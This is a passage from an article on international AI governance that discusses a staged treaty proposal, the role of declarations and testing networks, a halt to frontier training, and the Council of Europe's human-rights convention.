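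They have therefore drafted a text in advance that would take effect in stages, while accepting that the political will for it does not yet exist. Belfield also expects a gradual process, starting from the testing network and the summits. On this view, declarations are useful preparation, because inspectors could verify little without common tests and some practice in sharing results. But governments may equally treat a declaration as a substitute for the treaty, and President Trump's refusal in September 2026 to put "brakes" on AI suggests that the more demanding proposals will have to wait.

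A halt to frontier training would also leave most present harms unaddressed. Scher and colleagues want people to keep their existing AI applications, which include programs that select workers for dismissal or assess borrowers. The closest thing to a worldwide binding agreement on such harms is the Council of Europe's convention, which concerns human rights and sets no limits on training.
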